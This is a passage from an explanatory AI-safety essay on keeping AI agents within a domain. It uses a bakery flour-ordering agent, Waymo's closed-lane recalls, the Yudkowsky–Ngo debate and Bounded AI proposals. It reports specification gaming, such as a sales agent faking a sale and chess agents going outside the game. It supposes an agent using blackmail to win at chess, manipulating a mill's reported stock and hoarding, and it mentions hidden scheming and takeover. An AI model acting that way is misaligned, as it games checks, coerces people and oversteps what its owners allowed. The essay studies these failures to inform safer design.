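Evidence about individual firms is more useful here. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used natural disasters as a test, because a flood or hurricane hits a supplier for reasons unrelated to how well its customers are doing. They relied on the customer-supplier links that publicly listed firms report, according to an article on the economics website VoxEU. Suppliers hit by a disaster caused substantial output losses for their customers, especially when they made specific inputs, which are hard to replace. The customers' market value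 also fell, and the losses spread to their other suppliers, just as a bakery that can't get flour stops buying yeast.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) studied the earthquake that struck eastern Japan in 2011. Because it hit one region without warning, they could look for its effects on firms elsewhere that traded with firms there. They found disruption among both suppliers and customers, including indirect ones. Putting these effects into a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Carvalho told Jesus College, Cambridge, that the stricken area had plenty of fishing, some manufacturing and a nuclear plant, but was too small a part of the economy to explain the national slowdown on its own.

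In an earlier version of the study, released in 2014, Carvalho and colleagues looked separately at firms in the area that had gone out of business. Sales growth suffered among their customers, their customers' customers, and firms one link further along. They also found that firms with partners in the affected area tended to set up new trading links, which is one way a supply chain recovers.

Neither study measured the effect of somebody buying too much, which may differ from the effect of an earthquake. But a mill that has promised all its flour to one bakery leaves its other customers without flour, much as a flooded mill would. The studies suggest that harm spreads when the missing input is hard to replace. An order for 500 kg of ordinary flour from a well-stocked mill probably goes unnoticed. Buying a control board that only one factory in Japan makes could cause more harm than the size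 of the order suggests, if the agent buys the last one and another bakery can't use its oven for a month.

Small orders also stop being small when many agents place them together. Suppose $N$ bakery agents each order somewhat more or less than usual, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The total then varies with standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}$$

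For 10,000 agents and $s = 100$ kg, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between agents | Typical swing in total orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 tonnes |
| 0.1 | about 316 tonnes |
| 1 | 1,000 tonnes |

Human buyers also read the same news, but they differ in temperament, habits and how quickly they act. Ten thousand copies of one model that read about a haulage strike at the same moment will probably differ much less. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their purchases makes the swing in the total over thirty times larger than if they acted independently.

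### An order form with a quota

A bakery has to trade, so its owner can let the agent do so through a narrow interface. For example, the agent may order up to 200 kg of flour a week from one named mill at list price. This is stricter than an allowlist entry for flour orders because it also sets the price and caps the total. If a loaf takes 300 g of flour, Friday's 500 loaves need 150 kg, which leaves 50 kg of the quota.

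The quota firmly limits what the agent takes directly. It can order at most 10.4 tonnes in a year, and in any week it can leave the mill's other customers at most 200 kg worse off. The fixed list price also makes the agent wait its turn. If it were free to pay triple, it could outbid every other bakery for the last sacks before a holiday.

A quota also makes the planning model's frozen forecast more accurate. A mill that sells 20 tonnes a week loses only 1% of that to the bakery, so it carries on almost as usual, as the forecast assumes. The forecast is less accurate for a village mill that sells 800 kg a week, because the same quota is a quarter of its output.

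What happens beyond the mill is less certain. Suppose each firm in the chain passes on a fraction $r$ of any change it receives. An order of size $q$ then causes a total change of

$$q\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{q}{1-r}, \qquad 0 \leq r < 1$$

For an order of 200 kg, that comes to 400 kg if $r = 0.5$ and 2,000 kg if $r = 0.9$. The designer controls $q$ but can only estimate $r$, and if $r$ reaches 1, perhaps because a rumour of shortage makes every buyer order extra, the quota no longer limits the total.

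The agent can also build up a stockpile by ordering the full 200 kg every week and using only 150, which would leave a spare tonne after 20 weeks. That might be sensible or wasteful, but the owner never decided on it. A cap on the amount in the storeroom would prevent it. Ten thousand agents that each stay within the quota can still order 2,000 tonnes in the same week. Only a limit that they all share, such as rationing by the mill, would prevent that.

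Most importantly, 200 kg is a modest amount in an ordinary week and may be far too much after a failed harvest. The owner could tie the quota to the mill's stock $M$, in kilograms:

$$q_{\max} = \min(200,\; 0.02\,M)$$

The agent could then order 200 kg when the mill has 20 tonnes and only 100 kg when it has 5 tonnes. But this brings back a control incentive, because a larger stock now means a larger quota. The agent gains from anything that raises the mill's reported stock, such as a message warning of heavy demand ahead. The mill's staff should therefore set the figure without advice from the agent.

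### Critch's boundaries

*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, tries to define boundaries in general, starting from familiar examples such as a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. Its main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, observing the outside doesn't help you predict what the inside will do next. For example, if the bakery agent learns about the world only through its inbox, someone who has read the inbox and knows the agent's internal state can't predict its next move any better by also watching the mill.

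Critch divides the world into four parts.

- The viscera $V$ are the inside, here the agent's memory and program.
- The active boundary $A$ is what the inside mostly controls, such as outgoing emails and orders.
- The passive boundary $P$ is what the outside mostly controls, such as incoming emails and sensor readings.
- The environment $E$ is everything else.

Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks in each direction with conditional mutual information. $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is how much $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $Z$.

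$$\text{Infiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I(V_{t+1},A_{t+1};\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I(P_{t+1},E_{t+1};\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t)$$

$\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the leaks at different times, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. Suppose that on one day out of a hundred, there is a one-half probability that a builder next door cuts the agent's power without warning. That day's infiltration is 1 bit. If nothing else leaks, the boundary looks almost perfect by the average, which is 0.01 bits, but badly broken by the maximum, which is 1 bit.

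These measures would help a designer find unintended channels, such as the radio signal that Cohen and colleagues' metal cage is meant to block. They don't restrict plan B, because exfiltration counts only influence that bypasses the active boundary. The agent books its flour by email, which is part of that boundary, so it could book all the flour at six mills and its exfiltration would still be zero.

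Critch has a separate idea about which crossings are acceptable. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's own decision-making keeps working and leads Bailey to open up too. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems as a way to coordinate, though he calls this speculation. By Critch's criterion, an agent that hacks the mill's computer or threatens its clerk violates the mill's boundary. But a mill that freely sells its flour has agreed to the crossing, and nobody has crossed the other bakeries' boundaries, even though there is no flour left for them to buy.

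His definition also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going. A bakery does that as a business, but "Friday's loaves" and "baking" don't, so a designer who wants one of those as the domain can use the blanket but not the whole definition.

It is also hard to draw a boundary around something that moves. If the variables describe conditions at fixed points in space, no fixed set of points will surround a delivery van that may take either of two roads. Critch doesn't require the parts to be separate regions of space, so a designer could use a variable such as "the contents of the van, wherever it is". But then someone must already have distinguished the van from its surroundings, which is much of what a definition of boundaries was supposed to do.

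Like Kulveit's penalty, Critch's measures also fail to detect any channel that never varies, because they rely on mutual information. If nobody ever cuts the agent's power, infiltration through the power supply is zero, even though anyone with a key to the fuse box could cut it. To find such a channel, a designer has to ask what would happen if someone interfered with it.

### When the system learns better concepts

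Even a well-placed boundary is stated in some set of concepts, and a system that keeps learning may replace them. If it does, the boundary refers to things that the system's new model of the world no longer contains in the same form. Alignment researchers call this an ontological crisis.

Suppose the owner limits the agent to "the shop's own flour". In the agent's early model, that means the sacks in the storeroom. Later it reads enough contracts to learn that flour belongs to whoever holds the legal title. The domain now includes forty tonnes in a distant silo that the bakery paid for in advance, but not a sack in the storeroom that the mill owns until the bakery pays the invoice. The agent can reserve flour all over the country and sincerely report that it has stayed inside its domain.

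In symbols, the rule is a function $f$ that sorts the states of the old model into "inside" and "outside". To use it with a new model, the agent needs a translation $\phi$ from new states $s'$ to old ones, and the boundary becomes

$$f(\phi(s'))$$

One translation might go by where the flour is and another by who owns it. If the bakery has always paid on delivery, both give the same answer for every sack in its records, so we can't tell from the records which one the owner meant. They give different answers in unusual cases such as the silo, and an agent searching for more flour has a reason to find those cases.

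A cautious agent could treat something as inside its domain only if every plausible translation puts it there, and ask about the rest. It would use the sacks that are both paid for and in the storeroom, and ask about the silo and the unpaid sacks. The more translations it considers, the more often it has to ask.

This is another argument for interfaces with quotas. Ordinary code checks the order form, and it processes "200 kg" and the mill's account number the same way however the agent's ideas about flour develop. The check can still go out of date if the mill changes hands or starts selling flour for others, but the agent can't change it by learning.

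### Driverless cars and a closed lane

Makers of driverless cars have had to draw boundaries for machines that work in public. They use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes this definition from SAE J3016, an engineering standard for automated driving. The conditions can include places, times of day, weather and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, which describes an international standard on the subject, they can be static or dynamic. Only a system at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited domain.

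A driverless car's domain is a set of combinations of place and condition. The same stretch of road can be inside it at noon and outside it in fog, and the car has to detect the change. According to a best-practice guide from AVSC, an industry consortium, the manufacturer defines the domain, and systems from different developers perceive its conditions differently from one another and significantly differently from humans.

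Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The company told FOX 11 that it did not limit which freeway routes its cars could take in Los Angeles (*Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). A map of permitted roads would therefore have put every freeway lane there inside the domain. But when road crews close a lane to work in it, a taxi should stay out, even if the map permits that lane.

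Starting in the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble staying out of construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that had been planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

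The filing gives two causes, which can occur together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Better sensors could help a car recognise the zone, but they won't help if it sees the cones and still ranks another danger higher, because that mistake lies in how it weighs its choices.

Waymo paused freeway rides and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how three cars entered a closure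 on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy.

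The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It also says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, cautions that the software keeps changing, so past results may not reflect how today's cars drive. Even if the figure holds, a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be unreliable at staying within its domain. In a large fleet, even rare mistakes happen often: if the cars met 1,000 closures a week and handled 99.9% of them correctly, one car a week would still drive into an area where people are working.

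Waymo has gone back to a cruder boundary, keeping its cars off freeways, while it looks for a better solution. A car can check whether a road is a freeway far more easily than whether the lane ahead is closed, so this boundary is more reliable, but it also rules out freeway trips that would have gone safely. Waymo took a similar approach after its cars drove into flooded streets earlier in the year. According to a recall letter from NHTSA, the company's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on where the cars could operate and to update their maps.

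The bakery's quota also depends on conditions, because it was set for an ordinary week at the mill. An agent that sees only the order form can't tell when the harvest has failed. Part of Waymo's remedy in the spring was to identify planned closures in advance, so that each car didn't have to discover them on the road. The mill could similarly suspend the agent's account whenever flour runs short.

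## Great skill in one domain without general planning

Even a perfect boundary would be of little use if the system inside it could only do easy work, like the bakery agent's job, which a modest scheduling program could do. Using a domain-restricted AI for a hard task, such as breeding wheat that resists a new disease, raises the question of whether a system can be brilliant at one subject without also being good at general planning, the ability to find plans that work in almost any field.

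### Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated this with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in a series of online conversations. Yudkowsky made roughly four main claims.

1. Solving a hard problem means searching for actions that lead to a wanted result.
2. The methods that make such a search succeed are much the same in every field.
3. Training a system until it is very good at hard problems tends to produce those general methods.
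4. A system that has them is close to being able to make plans far outside its own field.

Ngo thought some work needs much less search than other work, though he didn't deny that search matters. Mathematics seemed to him to depend more on recognising patterns than running a company does, since a chief executive also needs long-term memory, motivation and consistency over years. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, as when people prove a small result because they need it for a bigger one.

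Yudkowsky illustrated how fields share their methods with the example of a system that drives red cars. He said nobody could train it to drive them very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He also pointed out that the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, and people design cars anyway. Ngo countered that we tend to lump our abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen. He said someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any mind that can see to be able to hear as well.

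Ngo's best argument comes from evolution. Human brains developed under pressure to survive and compete with other people, and hardly any of that pressure rewarded science. An AI trained on science would be rewarded mainly for science and hardly at all for competing with people. It should therefore be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at physics than one that is equally good at seizing power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people will overestimate the difference in difficulty as long as they don't know what the two tasks have in common.

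He conceded that a system might prove a famous open conjecture by combining a vast number of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics in the general way that people do. He thought science was more dangerous because people have to judge the results, whereas a program can check a formal proof. The system also has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, and designing experiments is already a kind of planning. He said a system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer, but he couldn't think of a way to save the world with it.

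That last remark explains a lot of the disagreement. Yudkowsky was looking for a job for AI that would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Ngo hoped that AI could help with alignment research before it became dangerous. Someone who only wants better wheat needs far less from an AI than either of them did.

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a system's skill at its task is $s$, and its general planning ability $p$ rises in proportion, so that $p = ks$. The task requires a skill of at least $s_0$, and the system becomes dangerous when its planning ability reaches $p_0$. A system can then be both useful and safe only if

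$$k\,s_0 < p_0$$

With $s_0 = 60$ and $p_0 = 50$, the task is safe if $k = 0.5$, since planning ability only needs to reach 30, but unsafe if $k = 0.9$, which gives 54. A harder task with $s_0 = 120$ is unsafe even at $k = 0.5$, which gives 60. Ngo thinks $k$ is fairly low, at least for intellectual work, and that training can keep it low. Yudkowsky thinks $k$ is high by default and that the tasks that matter have a high $s_0$. Real abilities don't lie on a single line, but the model shows why success on one easy task doesn't settle the argument.

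Ngo also suggested keeping $k$ low by never rewarding the traits that long plans need. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might understand the data very well and still lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky answered that systems can exceed such limits, recalling a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens and later handled about 4,000.

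Yudkowsky expected that the first alignment method to work in practice, if one ever did, would consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need for its job. But he doubted this could be enough, because some of the thinking the job required would be dangerous too.

### The same argument for nine different tasks

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a lightly fictionalised conversation between its author and John Wentworth, the researcher who proposed "locality". It focuses on the plans rather than the AI, using the example of a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The fictionalised Wentworth says that most of the plans that work involve gathering resources, and that most ways of gathering resources are bad for people, because very few plans happen to respect everything people care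 about. An AI that only prints plans has to search the same list as one that carries them out.

A reply, evidently by Ngo, replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task but plainly fails for chess, so it must depend on something about the task that the dialogue leaves out.

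One commenter suggested that the missing factors are how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is hard but isolated. Founding a large company is hard and not isolated, because it requires outwitting competitors, and a system that can do that may not be far from being able to outwit people in general. This seems the most useful answer in the discussion, though it leaves open how hard a task has to be before it becomes dangerous, as someone pointed out in the next reply.

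Ngo's side also conceded that a system with more general planning ability would do most of these tasks better. It claims only that a system can do them *very well* without that ability, so training for excellent performance needn't produce it. Ngo doesn't expect the first AI that makes major scientific discoveries to be narrow by today's standards, but he hopes it will be much better at science than at gaining power. At some level of ability, that difference would no longer be reassuring, because a system could be relatively bad at gaining power and still be good enough to gain it.

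### Chess, on the board and off it

A chess engine picks its move by a formula like

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in L(s)} v(s,m)$$

where $L(s)$ is the list of legal moves in position $s$ and $v$ is the engine's estimate of how good each one is. One commenter in the discussion of goal-directedness imagined a different way to win. The AI tells its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair, and he loses as gracefully as he can. A chess engine can't rank that plan above its best move or below it, because the plan isn't in $L(s)$.

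A general system asked to win the game chooses among all the plans its actions make possible, as the bakery agent does. If it can send messages, one of those plans is to ask the question about Madrid. Suppose honest play wins with probability 0.60 and the hint wins with probability 0.95. The system then chooses the hint, unless its objective penalizes blackmail.

Chess shows that superhuman skill is possible without general planning, at least in domains where, unlike in the flour trade, a designer can list every permitted action and give an exact rule for what each one does.

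The general system also has a milder way off the board. As another commenter observed, a person who had to beat a grandmaster wouldn't spend years studying chess, but would get hold of a strong engine. The weaker a system is inside its domain, the more it gains by leaving. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models at the game. Against chess engines, OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of only 758. The standard formula for a player's expected score against an opponent is

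$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

A player rated 758 can expect to score about one point in 23,000 games against an engine rated 2,500. A model with those odds has almost nothing to gain from thinking harder about its next move, though newer models may play far better.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues gave language-model agents the task of winning at chess, and some of the agents went outside the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner regard that experiment as a toy setting and present a more varied set of eight for studying specification gaming, also called reward hacking. In one setting, a sales agent short of its quarterly quota can reach it by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, an email assistant decides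 whether its user should read a colleague's message recommending a better email assistant.

Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Telling a model not to exploit the weakness, or letting it give up, reduced the gaming a lot but did not eliminate it. More time to reason raised the average rate for all six models compared, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

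The most relevant result for the dispute about general methods is that models gamed their tasks more often after additional reinforcement learning on reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, one in each pair with this extra training, and found increases of between 32% and 170%. The training data always included mathematics and programming. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the others, which included the sales job and the email assistant.

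This gives Yudkowsky some support, because habits from one kind of work appeared in another. The support is weaker than it looks, because some of the models had also trained on a broader range of tasks, and some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. The cheating also stayed close to the task. A model that invents a summary of a missing article isn't planning across the world. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further than any model in these tests.

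### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal from early 2025, tries to turn Ngo's hope into a design goal. Mateusz developed it with a colleague, Justin, at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. A Bounded AI can have effects large enough to deliver the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence, but those effects stay within a chosen domain and obey limits there that prevent serious damage.

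To judge whether a system qualifies, a designer has to say how large its effects can be and whether people could stop them in time, both inside and outside the domain. The answers for a bakery agent with a flour quota might look like this.

| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the shop | At worst, a day's loaves are lost | Yes, the owner can turn off the ovens |
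| Outside the shop | At most 200 kg less flour a week for the mill's other customers | Only until the lorry leaves the mill |

The system counts as bounded if these answers show that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants tighter limits outside the domain, where the designer usually has less control. The less certain the limits are, the more important it is that people can interrupt the system. Interrupting it works only if people notice the harm before it becomes unacceptable, so it wouldn't help with a shortage that nobody reports to the bakery.

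The proposal depends on a conjecture about which combinations of abilities are possible. Let $c$ be a list of a system's abilities, $B(c)$ the benefit it can deliver and $H(c)$ the worst harm it can do. The "Goldilocks Zone" is the set

$$G = \{\, c : B(c) \geq b \ \text{ and } \ H(c) < h \,\}$$

for some required benefit $b$ and some limit on harm $h$. The conjecture is that $G$ isn't empty and that developers can obtain the main benefits of superintelligence while staying inside it. Systems in the zone would be very good at some things and poor at others.

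Mateusz cites as evidence the very uneven abilities of language models at the time. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Such examples show that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but they go out of date quickly, and a weakness nobody designed is a poor safeguard. The evidence from humans is mixed. Dyslexia impairs one ability and leaves general intelligence intact, but people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

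The most detailed example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It reads the literature, decides which groups of chemicals to search, and designs and runs experiments on cells or miniature organs grown in a dish. A trusted person, or an automated system that doesn't use AI, checks every experiment before it runs. The search favours drugs similar to ones that researchers have already tested, and promising drugs still go through full trials. The assistant must not be good at modelling human psychology or society, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself to another machine.

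The list is sensible, but some of the required abilities make the forbidden ones harder to prevent. The assistant has to search the internet, which is full of text about people and computers. Even if a developer filtered such text out of its training data, the assistant might still find it online. Preferring familiar drugs could also make the assistant miss the most valuable discovery, which may be unlike any existing drug.

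Other parts of a system can also limit a model. Mateusz describes a deliberately odd proposal in which developers train a scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI translates the scientist's answers into English, but only if they concern medical research. To manipulate a person, the scientist would have to get a message past the translator. The scheme relies on the translator to recognise a manipulative message that looks like medical research.

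### When the useful skill is the harmful one

In some domains, restricting an AI to one subject will not help. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. The examples include driverless cars, software that lives depend on, medical research and psychotherapy.

Drug research shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose a program estimates the toxicity $T(x)$ of any compound $x$. A chemist who wants a safe drug uses it to find

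$$\arg\min_x T(x)$$

and a poisoner changes one word in the program to find

$$\arg\max_x T(x)$$

Both searches lie entirely within chemistry and use the same knowledge. A developer can still control who uses the program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a model specialised for life-science research, which OpenAI offers only to organisations that meet its conditions for trusted access. Restricting access guards against the poisoner, but not against a fault in the system's own goals.

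High-risk domains also tempt developers. If a system can do a great deal of good, they have a motive to believe it is safe, and Mateusz warns that they will concentrate on the small, near-term failures that cost them money. Bounded AI requires a good understanding of the domain, which rules out fully automating alignment research, the job Ngo had in mind. Mateusz would let AI do only the parts of that research that people can reliably check.

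Mateusz leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. If it does, a system might drift out of it as it learns, or people might push it out by giving it new tools. A very capable system might also scheme in ways its written reasoning doesn't reveal. One commenter wrote that, with our current understanding, it seems hard to get an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but doesn't also reason well about how to take over the world.

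### AlphaFold and the mathematics of 2026

The best example of a valuable narrow system is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Mateusz cites it as an existing Bounded AI because it can remove bottlenecks in biology and won't cause a global catastrophe on its own.

AlphaFold shows that a system can be extremely useful without making plans. Biologists still do the general planning when they choose which protein to study and what to do with the answer. AlphaFold therefore provides little evidence about jobs in which the system itself has to decide what to try next, as the laboratory assistant does. Its problem was also unusually well defined, with a known input and a protein shape that experiments can measure.

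In mathematics, by contrast, many of the leading results of 2026 came from general models, which can also write software and emails. The Riemann hypothesis, which the discussion of goal-directedness used as an example of a task nobody knew how to program, was proved in November with the help of AI. In 2021, Ngo imagined a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps nothing else, but the companies that reached that level mostly did so with systems that also understand many other subjects.

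The success of general models in mathematics shows that general training can produce great mathematical skill. Such training is probably also the most convenient route for a company that wants to sell the same model for every kind of work. But this success doesn't show that mathematics requires general planning. Testing that would require spending a similar amount of money and computing power on a system that learns only mathematics. A proof also isn't dangerous just because a general model found it, since a simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

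The most skilled system available to a designer will therefore usually know far more than its job requires. A bakery that uses such a system can't assume it will be unable to think of plan B, so the designer has to limit it through its permitted actions, its objective or the model it plans with.

### Microsoft's plan for specialised superintelligence

Microsoft is the best-known company to argue for keeping AI systems within domains. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out the idea in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) when he launched a new research team. He wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee the safety of a system that is smarter than people and keeps improving. He proposed systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy, and argued that a series of these would be easier to align and contain than one unlimited system.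 In *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Axios also saw a commercial motive, since Microsoft had just renegotiated its deal with OpenAI and wanted to catch up in the race to build general AI.

Suleyman's main example was medicine. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and challenge one another's conclusions. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. The doctors worked alone, on cases that would normally go to specialists.

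However, MAI-DxO runs on general models, and the researchers also tested some of those models without it. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives these results for the difficult cases.

| General model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

On emergency cases, adding MAI-DxO to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 made almost no difference. On difficult cases, adding it to GPT-5 cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), the study attributes much of the improvement in accuracy to the underlying language models.

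So the medical system is a general model with a specialised layer around it. That can still be a domain restriction, because in the test the agents could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. But the layer limits the system's actions without reducing its knowledge. Suleyman's claim that specialised systems are easier to contain therefore depends on how reliably the layer limits those actions, especially when the system moves from simulated patients to a hospital's computers.

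Microsoft and Mayo Clinic are building a model for medicine, which Infobae reports is due in 2027. Mayo Clinic plans to use it first within its own hospitals. Most of what Microsoft has released since the essay is broader. *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the first large set, from June. The main one was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for a wide range of tasks, and the others handled programming, images, transcription and speech. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that in August Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, described a plan to build the company's own leading models and then tune them for particular industries.

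Microsoft's latest models are better evidence that specialised systems can compete. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the company's cybersecurity model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Its programming model reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. A customer who needs only one kind of work may therefore have good reason to choose a specialised model.

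But a low price doesn't keep a system's plans local. Microsoft is selling these models to customers who want to run agents around the clock, and an agent that writes software can affect anything the software controls. Cybersecurity is also a high-risk domain in Mateusz's sense, because people can use the same skill to find flaws for repair or for attack.

### Work that can't be done locally

Some valuable jobs have no local version. The loss from a restriction is the difference between the best plan overall and the best plan inside the domain $D$:

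$$\text{loss} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} V(\pi)$$

For the bakery agent, that is $0.98 - 0.90 = 0.08$, which most owners could accept. For an agent whose job is to keep a whole county supplied with flour, every useful plan changes what mills and carriers do, so a designer who forbids such changes leaves the agent with no useful plan.

Splitting such a job into local pieces can also be expensive. Suppose two bakeries each need 10 tonnes of flour, and two mills each have 10 tonnes. Delivery costs the following amounts per tonne.

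| | From mill X | From mill Y |
|---|---|---|
| To bakery 1 | £10 | £20 |
| To bakery 2 | £20 | £90 |

If an agent sees only bakery 1, it orders from mill X, because mill X is cheaper. Bakery 2 then has to use mill Y, and the total bill is $100 + 900 = £1{,}000$. A planner that sees both bakeries sends bakery 1 to mill Y and bakery 2 to mill X, for $200 + 200 = £400$.

Prices can sometimes coordinate local agents without a central planner. If mill X charged £15 a tonne more than mill Y, bakery 1 would switch to mill Y and bakery 2 would still prefer mill X, so two local agents would arrive at the cheaper arrangement. Read's pencil gets made this way. But a mill needs time to find the right price, and a county that has just lost its harvest may not have enough.

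Suleyman's own domains include work of this kind. The energy goals cover electricity grids, water systems, manufacturing and supply chains, which together make up much of an economy. He also wants to offer everyone an AI companion that would help them learn, get things done and feel supported, so its domain would be a person's whole life. The companion would also need a good model of human psychology, which Mateusz's laboratory assistant must not have. Keeping a system inside a domain that wide rules out very little.

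Developers also have reasons to widen domains that start out narrow. Suleyman describes a collective action problem in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Mateusz makes a similar point about Tool AI. Its users gain by letting it act, and its definition is vague enough that a developer could satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. Mateusz thinks Bounded AI would reduce both problems, because it allows a system to act within its domain, but admits that it wouldn't remove them.

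The bakery's owner would feel this pressure too. If 500 loaves sell for £3 each, a failed Friday costs her £1,500 in sales. An agent confined to plan A fails in 8 more weeks out of 100 than one that uses plan B, so the restriction costs her about £6,200 a year, minus whatever the reservations would have cost. The bakeries that can still find flour on Wednesday benefit from her restraint, but they don't pay her for it. If one of them lets its own agent use plan B, her deliveries become less reliable and she has more reason to lift the restriction.
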